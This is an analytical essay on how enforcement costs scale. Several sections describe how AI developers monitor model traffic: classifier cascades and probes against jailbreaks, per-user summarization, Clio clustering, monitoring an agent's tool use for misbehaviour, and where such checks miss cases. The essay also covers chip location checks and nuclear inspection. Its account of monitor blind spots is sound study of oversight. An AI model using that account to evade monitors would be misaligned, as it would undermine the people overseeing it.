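BIS gives credit to companies that report their own violations, which it calls voluntary self-disclosure. In January 2026, it settled with Exyte, a German engineering company whose Shanghai subsidiary had helped supply more than 800 items to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. SMIC was on the Entity List, so companies needed a licence to supply it with items covered by US export rules. According to Mondaq (2026), the items, which included flowmeters and pressure transmitters, were worth about $2.85 million and were used to build a chip factory. BIS alleged 13 violations, all of which Exyte had reported itself. Exyte paid $1.5 million, while the legal maximum was over $5 million.

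If Exyte expected the maximum fine if caught, confessing would have lowered its expected fine only if it thought the chance of being caught was above roughly 30%. Companies also have to consider their reputation, legal costs and the risk that an employee will report the violation first. Rewards for informants may therefore lead to more confessions as well as more tips.

*US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that David Peters, the enforcement chief at BIS, suggested at a hearing that penalties could start at four times the value of the illegal transaction, but cautioned against discouraging self-disclosure. BIS can do both if it keeps the penalty for confessing low. In Exyte's case, a penalty of four times the value would have been $11.4 million. With the settlement still at $1.5 million, confessing would have been worthwhile at a 13% chance of being caught.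 If BIS had quadrupled both the penalty and the settlement, Exyte would have had no additional reason to confess.

Confessions come mostly from companies that have assets and compliance staff and expect to stay in the market. A smuggler that can abandon one shell company and register another has little to gain from confessing. Reducing penalties for those who confess therefore saves the most enforcement effort on actors that were already fairly easy to punish. If inspections do not keep pace with the number of firms, established companies will also have less reason to confess.

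### More reports than staff can read

A programme that makes reporting easy also attracts reports that waste time. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in 2025, and the same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. Even without theirs, the SEC received nearly 500 tips in 2025 for each of the 31 enforcement actions that led to awards that year. Many of those awards were for older tips, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how many tips prove useful.

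Suppose an analyst needs four hours to assess a tip and can therefore handle 400 a year. Assessing 27,000 tips would take 68 analysts, 30 of whom would work only on the tips from those two people. Software can filter out duplicates, but someone still has to judge whether an unusual accusation is true. Banks' reports of suspicious payments create the same problem on a much larger scale.

Authorities can discourage useless or false reports, but no available method stops all of them. The SEC can permanently bar people who submit three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. The chip bill would let BIS bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible, but it also allows anonymous reports, so a barred person could leave out their name. Informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury to receive a reward, which should deter people who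 invent accusations for money. The perjury requirement would do less to deter a company that wants no reward and hopes to burden a competitor with an investigation.

Delay can also reduce the supply of good information. The IRS pays informants 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, but they wait an average of 11 years, according to Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform*. At an interest rate of 5%, a reward of $1 million in 11 years is worth about $585,000 today, and many people would rather not wait that long. A House committee has approved a bill that would add interest to rewards paid more than a year after the IRS collects the money.

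Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026, before any reward programme had begun, that BIS investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The president's budget request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions. Under the chip bill, fines from successful tips could help pay for reviewing later ones, but the first tips would arrive long before the first fines. BIS would have to cover the initial costs from its existing budget and open a formal investigation of every credible report, so a surge in credible tips could take investigators away from their current cases.

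## Automated monitoring and the cost of human review

Reading tips and visiting firms take staff time, so their cost rises with the number of cases. Software can take over much of this work. Once a company has written and tested a program that recognises suspicious payments or AI conversations, checking another takes little computing time, so most of the cost of monitoring becomes fixed.

Suppose a company hosts an AI model that handles 100 million conversations a day. If each took five minutes to read, reading them all would require over a million full-time reviewers. A program to monitor them might cost $20 million to develop and a hundredth of a cent per conversation to run, or $3.65 million a year. If use doubled, the program's total cost for the first year would rise by only 15%.

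But the program can only flag a conversation as suspicious. Before the company bans a customer or calls the police, someone should check whether the flag is right.

### How many flags reach people

Suppose that 100 of the 100 million conversations are harmful. The program flags all of them, but it also wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 (a false positive rate of 0.1%). That produces about 100,000 flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,040 people working eight hours a day, including weekends, and only about one flagged conversation in 1,000 would be harmful.

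A program that is right about 99.9% of innocent conversations can therefore be wrong about almost everything it flags. If x is the share of conversations that are harmful, s the share of these that the program flags, and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = xs / (xs + (1 − x)f)

When harm is as rare as one conversation in a million, the false-positive rate f determines nearly all of the human review workload. The company can reduce that workload by running a second, more careful program on the flagged conversations.

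| Second check | Flags for people to review each day | Harmful conversations among them | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,100 | 100 | about 1,040 |
| Removes 99% of false flags | 1,100 | 100 | about 11 |
| Removes 99% of false flags and 20% of real ones | 1,080 | 80 | about 11 |

The last two rows cost almost the same, but in the last one 20 harmful conversations a day go unnoticed, or 7,300 a year. That may be acceptable for spam but not for help with a biological weapon. The company may not know about these misses, because its reviewers never see what the second check discards. They would have to read a random sample of about 15,000 discarded flags for a 95% chance of finding one real case, which would take five reviewers a month. It is cheaper to test the program on known harmful examples and count how many it misses.

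The second check also does not stop the number of reviewers from growing. With ten times as many conversations, and ten times as many harmful ones, the company would need about 115 reviewers. The 1,000 real cases alone would occupy ten of them. To manage with 11, the company would have to cut false flags to 100 a day out of a billion conversations, which would mean lowering the false positive rate after both checks from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million.

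Five minutes per flag may also be too short. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) discusses banks that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to check new clients. If software flags a decision, the reviewer needs specialist knowledge to judge whether the agent had good reasons or discriminated against the client. At an hour per case, the 1,100 daily flags would require about 138 reviewers instead of 11. People also get worse at the work when most alerts are false. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

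### A cheap check on everything

AI developers sort their traffic in much the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses programs called classifiers to score how likely a conversation is to be harmful. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including when a user attempts to get the model to ignore its safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak.

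In the first version, one classifier checked every request and another checked every answer. This added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic did not consider this increase, about 19 conversations, statistically significant.

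Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic reduced the cost. They began with a more expensive design, a single classifier that evaluates each answer together with the request. They then put a classifier about a third as costly in front of it and passed on only the traffic it flagged as suspicious, about 10% of the total. The smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the combined system's cost because it still had to process all the traffic.

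They therefore replaced it with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the AI model already computed while writing its answer. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found in testing |
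|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Smaller classifier first | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

The final system was the cheapest, and testers found the fewest weaknesses per query in it, although they found only one, which is too few for a precise comparison. It refused 0.05% of traffic in a one-month trial on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured when they ran their own copy of the older design on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a larger drop of 87%, from a starting rate of 0.38%.

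According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the computing cost of traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that is cheaper to run, because the same check would make up a larger share of the total cost. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, cutting the added cost from 23.7% to 1% would save $227 million a year. The remaining $10 million would still double if traffic doubled.

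These classifiers avoid most human review by refusing automatically. In the example with 100 million conversations, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 refusals a day, nearly all of them probably mistaken. The company would not need reviewers for them, but users would have to rephrase their questions or go without an answer.

*Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide which conversations its slower safety model should examine. But costs have not fallen everywhere. For Astra, OpenAI monitors every use of tools, such as running code, for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, and it describes the computing cost as significant. Keeping complete records of what agents do is also expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that firms match monitoring to risk, since an agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that checks loan applications.

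### When the cheap check misses cases

A cheap first check saves money only if it can tell harmful cases from harmless ones fairly well. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested this on the different problem of detecting web pages where a banner or pop-up covers the content. The researchers put a cheap detector in front of their model and ran both on 2,364 pages. Halving the number of pages that reached the model lost about a third of the true cases, and settings that kept nearly all of them saved almost nothing.

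Other simple checks do better. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) examines AI model filters that escalate only the cases a simple classifier is unsure about. In four of its five tests, escalating more or fewer cases hardly changed the overall accuracy. A developer therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy for each kind of harm, and measure it again as its users change.

### Summaries for human reviewers

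Some misuse is invisible in a single conversation. A user who asks an AI model to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but someone who asks for this thousands of times may be defrauding advertisers. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic began looking for such patterns when it let Claude operate computers in 2024.

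A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines the summaries, usually those of a single user, into a report that rates the possible harm and cites the most telling interactions. A reviewer reads the report and checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Staff therefore review one report per suspicious user instead of every suspicious interaction.

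Anthropic's staff compared some of the summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of these summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether there was harm. Reports on a user's interactions as a whole were harder to assess because they contain more interpretation. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although nobody had listed this as a harm to look for.

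### Patterns across many accounts

Looking at one user at a time can still miss a group that spreads its activity over many accounts. An operator that controls access to its model may face thousands of fraudulent accounts at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, present a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
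2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and a summary.
4. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and look more closely at the suspicious ones.

In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, covering all 100 million daily conversations in the example would cost about $18 million a year. A random sample of a million a day would cost about $180,000 a year and show the common patterns just as well, however much the traffic grew.

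In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. A single decision can thus remove a whole network, but staff still have to make it, because Anthropic does not ban accounts on the basis of Clio's clusters alone.

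Clio can also reduce false flags. Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged but that another model considered harmless. They found people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their monsters could do. Correcting one such error removes a whole group of false flags and saves review time from then on.

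The method is most useful against harms that add up over many conversations, such as spam and fraud. It misses a single extreme case because one conversation does not form a pattern.

### The objection from privacy

Automated monitoring lets a company examine everyone, including the vast majority who have done nothing wrong. Clio's ordinary reports protect users by leaving out small clusters and summaries that contain private information. But Anthropic switches off both protections when it uses Clio for safety, because it needs to identify the accounts involved. A small number of authorised staff can then link results to users and read conversations flagged as violations.

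The ordinary reports may reveal more than Anthropic intended. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of these conversations, though fewer were vulnerable in larger collections.

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers in a pilot in August 2026. An independent audit for the pilot could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover attacks by the outside researchers or people they know. They want a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues considered difficult to apply to written summaries.

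Monitoring across conversations also requires a company to keep records for some time. Many business customers had agreements that the developer would delete their data as soon as it had answered a request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5 because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. Customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept.

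In September 2026, Anthropic therefore announced a system that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Software checks the records for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends any flags to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff to review them.

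A bank may well review its flags faster than Anthropic could, because it knows what its employees are supposed to be doing. This arrangement protects an honest customer against a thief or a rogue employee. It offers much less protection if the customer itself is the violator, because the warning then goes to the violator.

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a different solution in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previews a way to look for misuse across interactions without keeping customers' requests and answers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders could not check the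 claim.

Both designs limit what the developer's staff can read, but software still analyses the conversations. Someone who objects to a machine searching their legal or medical questions gains little from either. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* argues that users deserve to know where and for how long a company stores their data, and what it does with the data. Another worry is that a company or government could later use the same system to search for political opinions. A legal limit on what the monitors may look for would address this.

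### Checks built into chips

A developer can monitor only models running on computers it can observe. A regulator that wants to know what happens to AI chips after their sale could build a check into the chips. This would cover every chip, rather than a sample as in Shavit's proposal, and would not require an inspector's visit.

One such check estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to answer a message:

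1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal must reach the chip and return, so the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server for each millisecond the reply takes. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres, or within about 1,000 if the signal travelled through optical fibre, where light is slower. Detours and busy networks lengthen the delay, so the true distance is usually shorter than this limit. With several servers, each limit gives a circle around one server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

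This is precise enough to show that a chip is in Sydney rather than China, but not which building it is in. Near a border, the circle may include both an allowed and a forbidden country unless a server is very close. A slow reply does not show that a chip has moved, so an official still has to find out what happened.

The costs resemble those of monitoring conversations. Suppose that the monitoring servers and software cost $10 million to set up and that 10 million chips each answer one check a week, at a hundredth of a cent per check. The checks would cost only $52,000 a year. But if 1% of chips stop answering each year for innocent reasons such as repairs, and each inquiry costs $200, the inquiries would cost $20 million a year. If one inquiry can cover a server with eight chips, the inquiries would cost $2.5 million. As with conversations, the authority saves most by reducing false alarms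 and grouping the cases that remain.

Under remote licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a digitally signed licence, which might expire after 90 days. Before renewing it, the authority checks who owns the chip and where it is. If the owner doesn't qualify, the chip slows down or stops when the licence expires. The authority doesn't need to find the chip or take the owner to court, so punishing an additional violator costs almost nothing.

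However, wrongly refusing to renew a chip's licence would do more damage than a mistaken flag. Ten million chips with four renewals a year need 40 million decisions. If the authority wrongly refuses one in 10,000, it shuts down 4,000 legitimate chips a year, some of which may be running a hospital's software. Owners would need a fast way to appeal, and people would have to decide the appeals. Whoever controls the licences could also switch off another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

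American legislators have concentrated on checking where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In its original form, the bill would require advanced chips to have a location check before export, and sellers would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Nvidia publicly opposed building remote shutdown switches into chips. In December 2025, it announced monitoring software, including a location feature, that data-centre owners could choose to install. The software can help honest owners keep track of their chips, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

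### Letting software handle compliance

Regulated firms can also automate their compliance work. Software could test an AI model, watch for incidents and write the reports a regulator requires. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that progress in AI will make many of these tasks much cheaper, so forecasts that ignore this progress overstate the cost of regulation. The savings could be considerable, since the paper cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

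Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that automation is unavoidable, because AI systems may combine dozens of models and change so often that an expert's assessment is out of date by the time it is finished. They propose an "Inspector" program that continuously looks for violations and a "Mechanic" program that repairs them. The Inspector would need complete, current and verifiable information about the system. How to verify information from outside suppliers without direct access to it remains unsolved.

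*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also suggests that a law could be written to take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. Its example is a rule covering models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The rule would come into force when a tool could recognise such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. This would limit the cost for small firms as well as large ones.

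Even with a tool that accurate, people would still have to review the models it flagged. If ten of 1,000 tested models were dangerous, it would flag about ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones. If 10,000 models were tested and still only ten were dangerous, about 100 of the 110 flags would be false. Testing that many models would also cost up to $100 million.

A law that takes effect only once the right software exists may come too late. The paper acknowledges that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools to check for them. It also lists duties that software cannot make much cheaper, such as guarding a data centre or waiting six months before releasing a model. A firm could give the software incomplete information, and a few suppliers could charge high prices for approved tools.

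Like the factories in Gujarat that hired their own auditors, a firm that chooses its own compliance software may prefer a tool that rarely finds anything wrong. The regulator could instead approve the tools and test them with cases whose answers it knows. It would then supervise a few suppliers, however many firms used their products. But if thousands of firms relied on the same tool, a single error would affect all of them, whereas human compliance officers at different firms tend to make different mistakes.

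## How to measure whether costs keep pace with the number of actors

Software, gatekeepers and ordered threats are all meant to make costs rise more slowly than the number of actors. An authority can check whether they do by using its own accounts to estimate the cost elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when the number of actors rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, cost grows in proportion to the number of actors. If it is near 0, cost hardly grows at all. If it is above 1, each additional actor costs more than the average actor so far, and enforcement may become unaffordable.

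### Estimating the elasticity from budgets

If an authority spent C₁ when it covered N₁ actors and C₂ when it covered N₂, the elasticity between those two years is

ε = ln(C₂/C₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

Suppose a regulator spends $10 million on 1,000 firms and, some years later, $13 million on 2,000. The elasticity is ln 1.3 / ln 2, or about 0.38. If prices rose by 10% in the meantime, spending in constant prices rose only to $11.8 million, and the elasticity is 0.24. With a longer series, an analyst can plot the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of the number of firms for each year. The slope of the best-fitting line is the elasticity.

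The estimate is only useful if N has changed a lot and little else has. Suppose the number of firms grows by 2% in a year when the regulator replaces its computers, which raises its costs by 3%. The formula gives an elasticity of 1.5, although the computers had nothing to do with the new firms. A change in the rule causes the same problem.

The elasticity also changes with the number of actors, N. If a design has a fixed cost F and a routine cost per actor a, its elasticity is aN / (F + aN). With a fixed cost of $10 million and a routine cost of $500 per actor, the elasticity is 0.05 at 1,000 actors, 0.33 at 10,000 and 0.83 at 100,000. Costs can therefore look almost flat in a small pilot even if they will later grow nearly in proportion to the number of actors.

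### When a flat budget is misleading

A low elasticity may only mean that nobody approved more money. Suppose a regulator spends $2.5 million a year to audit 5% of 1,000 firms. If the industry grows to 10,000 firms and the budget stays the same, the measured elasticity is zero, but the regulator now audits only 0.5% of firms. Keeping the old rate would have cost $25 million, so the elasticity at constant quality is 1. An analyst therefore needs to estimate what the old standard would cost at the new size, as well as what the regulator spent.

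Quality can also fall while the number of inspections stays the same. Inspectors with too many sites may spend two hours at each instead of two days, or put off the difficult ones. The authority's yearly count of visits would not show this, so the analyst also needs to know how long the visits took and what inspectors did during them.

The authority's accounts leave out what private firms spend. If the authority spends $10 million a year supervising five gatekeepers, however many customers they have, the elasticity of its own costs is zero. But if the gatekeepers spend $500 on each customer, the combined cost rises from $10.5 million with 1,000 customers to $15 million with 10,000, an elasticity of about 0.15. The elasticity would be higher still if the analyst could put a price on the customers' paperwork and delays.

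### Four designs compared

The table applies these calculations to the hypothetical regulator that pays $50,000 per inspection. Each gatekeeper costs $2 million to supervise, less than in the earlier example. The sample sizes come from the formula for random inspection.

| Design | 100 actors | 1,000 actors | 10,000 actors | Elasticity from 1,000 to 10,000 | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
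| Inspect everyone | $5m | $50m | $500m | 1 | A yearly visit to every actor |
| Audit a random 5% | $0.25m | $2.5m | $25m | 1 | A 5% yearly risk of a visit for every actor |
| Sample to find a 1% violation rate | $4.8m | $12.9m | $14.7m | 0.06 | A 95% chance of finding at least one violator if 1% violate |
| Five gatekeepers | $10.05m | $10.5m | $15m | 0.15 | A check of every customer before a sale |

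Gatekeepers cost $10 million plus $500 per actor, while inspecting everyone costs $50,000 per actor, so gatekeepers become cheaper at about 200 actors. They become cheaper than auditing 5% of actors only at 5,000 actors. A regulator with a few dozen firms has little reason to use gatekeepers unless it expects many more firms or needs to stop violations before they happen.

These costs pay for different results. The random audits visit 5% of actors each year, which is close to the rate that deterred firms in the earlier example. The sample has the lowest elasticity because the regulator uses it only to learn whether violations are common. With 10,000 actors, it covers too few to deter violations.

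The gatekeepers check everyone, but if each of the five independently has a 10% chance of serving a violator, one who tries them all has a 41% chance of succeeding. Many of the agents who replied in the shell-company experiments were less careful than this assumes.

### The nuclear inspectorate

The IAEA has long taken on more work under a limited budget. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards. The safeguards budget then grew along with the number of states and facilities, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. The elasticity in those years was therefore probably close to 1.

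It fell when the largest contributors began to impose "zero real growth" on United Nations organisations in the 1980s, allowing budgets to rise only with inflation. They later moved to a stricter policy of zero nominal growth, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026).

According to slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the amount of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium under inspection grew more than sixfold between 1984 and 2004, while the safeguards budget barely doubled. That is an elasticity of about 0.4. If the doubling includes inflation and prices rose by 80%, the elasticity in constant prices is below 0.1.

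This elasticity is with respect to material, not actors. More plutonium in a store that inspectors already visit adds less work than the same amount in a new plant. But the slides also report that the number of plants making nuclear fuel, where diversion is easiest, rose from a handful to 65 in two decades. So the budget probably grew more slowly than the work as well as the tonnage. Kollar and Mathews (2009), in *Evolution of Safeguards over Time*, compared facilities, material and budgets since 1970 and projected that zero real growth in budgets would soon leave large gaps in resources.

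More recent figures can't be used to estimate how costs change with the number of sites, because that number has hardly changed. Inspectors covered 1,314 facilities and other locations in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, and the IAEA put the number at over 1,300 in 2024. The amount of nuclear material did grow, though, by 24% between 2010 and 2018. Inspectors carried out 2,843 field verifications in 2017 and have carried out about 3,000 a year since.

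Inspectors' work has changed somewhat more. The 2023 figures below come from the IAEA, and the 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

| Activity | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Seals verified | 26,000 | over 24,000 |
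| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | over 2,800 |

The agency bought over 50% more images, while most of its on-site work decreased slightly. Images are a cheap way to monitor more places, but they cannot replace a sample of what is inside a container. Two years are too few to call this a trend, and part of the decline in on-site work may be due to Iran, where inspectors lost access to several sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025.

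The agency requested a regular budget of €427.7 million a year for 2024 and 2025, 39% of it for safeguards. That is about €167 million a year, or €128,000 for each of some 1,300 sites. An additional site could cost much less or much more than this average. Findlay (2025) points out in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* that a new reactor in a state with nuclear weapons adds little work, because the agency has fewer duties there. A first reactor in a country without a nuclear industry adds much more, particularly if it is a small modular reactor of a new type. The agency's secretariat cannot estimate what safeguards will cost in the coming decades.

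The regular budget also differs from the money the programme has. Safeguards depend on voluntary contributions, according to a Washington Tariff & Trade Letter article on a report by the US Congress's auditors, and leaving these out underestimates the cost. Approved budgets may also overstate what the agency can spend, since the United States and China, which owe 45% of the budget, have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026, the agency's head warned that it could not meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon.

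One indicator of whether quality has fallen is the number of states for which the agency can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It did so for 74 states in 2023 and for 75 in 2025, with evaluations of another 63 still under way, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). By this measure, quality has not fallen. But the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities because inspectors lacked access, a problem that more money would not have solved.

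### The chemical inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a register that makes it easier to track the number of sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to declare its relevant chemicals and facilities every year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). OPCW inspectors then regularly visit military and industrial facilities around the world (OPCW, *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2026).

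Dividing the number of declared industrial sites by the number of yearly inspections gives the average time between visits. If an inspectorate makes 250 visits a year, it visits each site every 20 years on average when there are 5,000 sites, and every 40 years when there are 10,000. The inspection budget has an elasticity of zero with respect to the number of sites, but only because each site is inspected half as often.

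Whether that matters depends on which sites are new. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. If all the growth is in Schedule 3 plants, which make chemicals with large commercial uses, inspectors can visit those less often and still visit the few Schedule 1 facilities as often as before. An analyst should therefore calculate the interval between inspections separately for each schedule. Declared sites may also increase because states have become better at reporting existing plants.

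Member states pay part of the cost. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how a national authority handles declarations, inspections and licensing in Britain. Chemical companies also have to collect the data and receive the inspectors. The OPCW's budget could stay level while these national costs grew with every new plant.

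### Measuring results as well as cost

An authority that wants to hold quality constant has to measure it. Random audits are the most direct way to estimate how many actors violate a rule. If the hypothetical regulator audits 500 of 10,000 firms at random and finds ten violators, its best estimate is a violation rate of 2%, and the true rate probably lies between 1% and 3.6%. The audits it already needs for deterrence can provide this estimate at no extra cost, but only if it chooses firms at random. If it picks suspicious firms, it will overestimate the rate.

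Audits miss violations that inspectors cannot recognise. They also miss actors who never registered, such as unlicensed firms, because the regulator draws its sample from the register. The estimate can therefore improve while violations move outside the register.

Testers can estimate how much a monitor overlooks by planting test cases. Suppose a gatekeeper's staff miss 20 of 100 undercover violators and catch 80 real ones in the same period. If real violators are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the staff caught about 80% of them, so there were about 100 in total. But testers can only plant the tricks they know. An experienced smuggler may be much harder to catch than an official pretending to be one, in which case the true number is higher.

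Black-market prices are a clue to how hard evasion is. Suppose a product costs $10,000 legally and smugglers lose a third of their shipments to seizures. They must charge $15,000 to break even, because they sell only two of every three units they buy. If the authority starts seizing half of all shipments, the break-even price rises to $20,000. An authority can track the premium over the legal price over time without catching anyone.

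But a premium may also rise because more people want the product, or fall because a legal substitute appears. It also doesn't measure quantity, since ten buyers or a thousand could be paying the higher price.

An authority can estimate how many units are missing by comparing how many factories produced with how many legitimate owners can account for. If factories made a million units and inspectors can trace 980,000, 20,000 are missing. But a small error in a large total has a big effect on the difference. If the count of traced units is off by 1%, the number missing could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 30,000. Some of those units may be broken or in a warehouse.

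This error grows with the size of the industry, even if the amount that would do serious harm stays the same. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Such a plant needs cameras and seals because the accounts alone could not reveal a theft.

Detection speed also matters, especially where banned actors come back. If an authority takes D days to detect a violator, who then takes E days to return under a new name, the violator is active for D/(D + E) of the time.

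| Days to detection | Days to re-entry | Share of time active | Cases per year from one violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 92% | 5.6 |
| 30 | 5 | 86% | 10.4 |
| 60 | 60 | 50% | 3.0 |

Detecting this violator twice as fast hardly reduces the time it is active and nearly doubles the authority's caseload. Slowing re-entry, for example by requiring a deposit or a verified identity, reduces both. If officials reported only the number of accounts they closed, the second row would look like the greatest success.

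The time to detection is hard to measure because an authority knows it only for the violators it has caught, so the average leaves out those who escape for years. The IAEA avoids this problem by setting a deadline in advance. Its goal, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran, is to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb within one month. By June 2026, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared stocks for nearly a year (Al-Monitor, 2026), so it had missed its deadline by a wide margin, whether or not anyone had diverted the uranium.

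An authority with such estimates can compare designs by cost per violation prevented. Suppose 500 of 10,000 firms would violate a rule if nobody enforced it. Gatekeepers reduce the number to 200 for $15 million a year, and random audits reduce it to 100 for $25 million. The average cost per violation prevented is $50,000 with gatekeepers and $62,500 with audits. But audits cost $10 million more than gatekeepers and prevent only 100 more violations. That is $100,000 for each additional violation prevented, which may be more than preventing it is worth.

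The figure of 500 is the hardest to establish, because nobody observes an industry both with and without enforcement. A regulator can estimate it more accurately by introducing a new design in randomly chosen regions first, much as researchers did with factories in Gujarat and taxpayers in Lima.

### What happens with ten times as many actors

Elasticities are based on past data, and a system that has handled steady growth may still fail when one of its steps reaches full capacity. An authority can look for that step in advance by multiplying the number of actors by ten and calculating the load on each step. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical regulator that currently covers 1,000 firms.

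| Step | Cases a year with 1,000 firms | Cases a year with 10,000 firms | Cases staff can handle | Step is full at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 firms |
| Review of software flags | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,000 firms |
| Investigation | 20 | 200 | 60 | 3,000 firms |
| Penalty | 10 | 100 | 15 | 1,500 firms |
| Appeal | 2 | 20 | 10 | 5,000 firms |

The regulator first reaches its limit on penalties, at 1,500 firms. Better software for flagging suspicious firms would only lengthen the queue of cases awaiting punishment. If the regulator expands its legal staff, the next limit is investigations, at 3,000 firms, followed by the review of flags.

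The calculation optimistically assumes that firms behave as before even when some violations go unpunished. The regulator should repeat the test with a higher violation rate. If twice as many firms violate, the penalty step reaches capacity at 750 firms, so the regulator is already overloaded.

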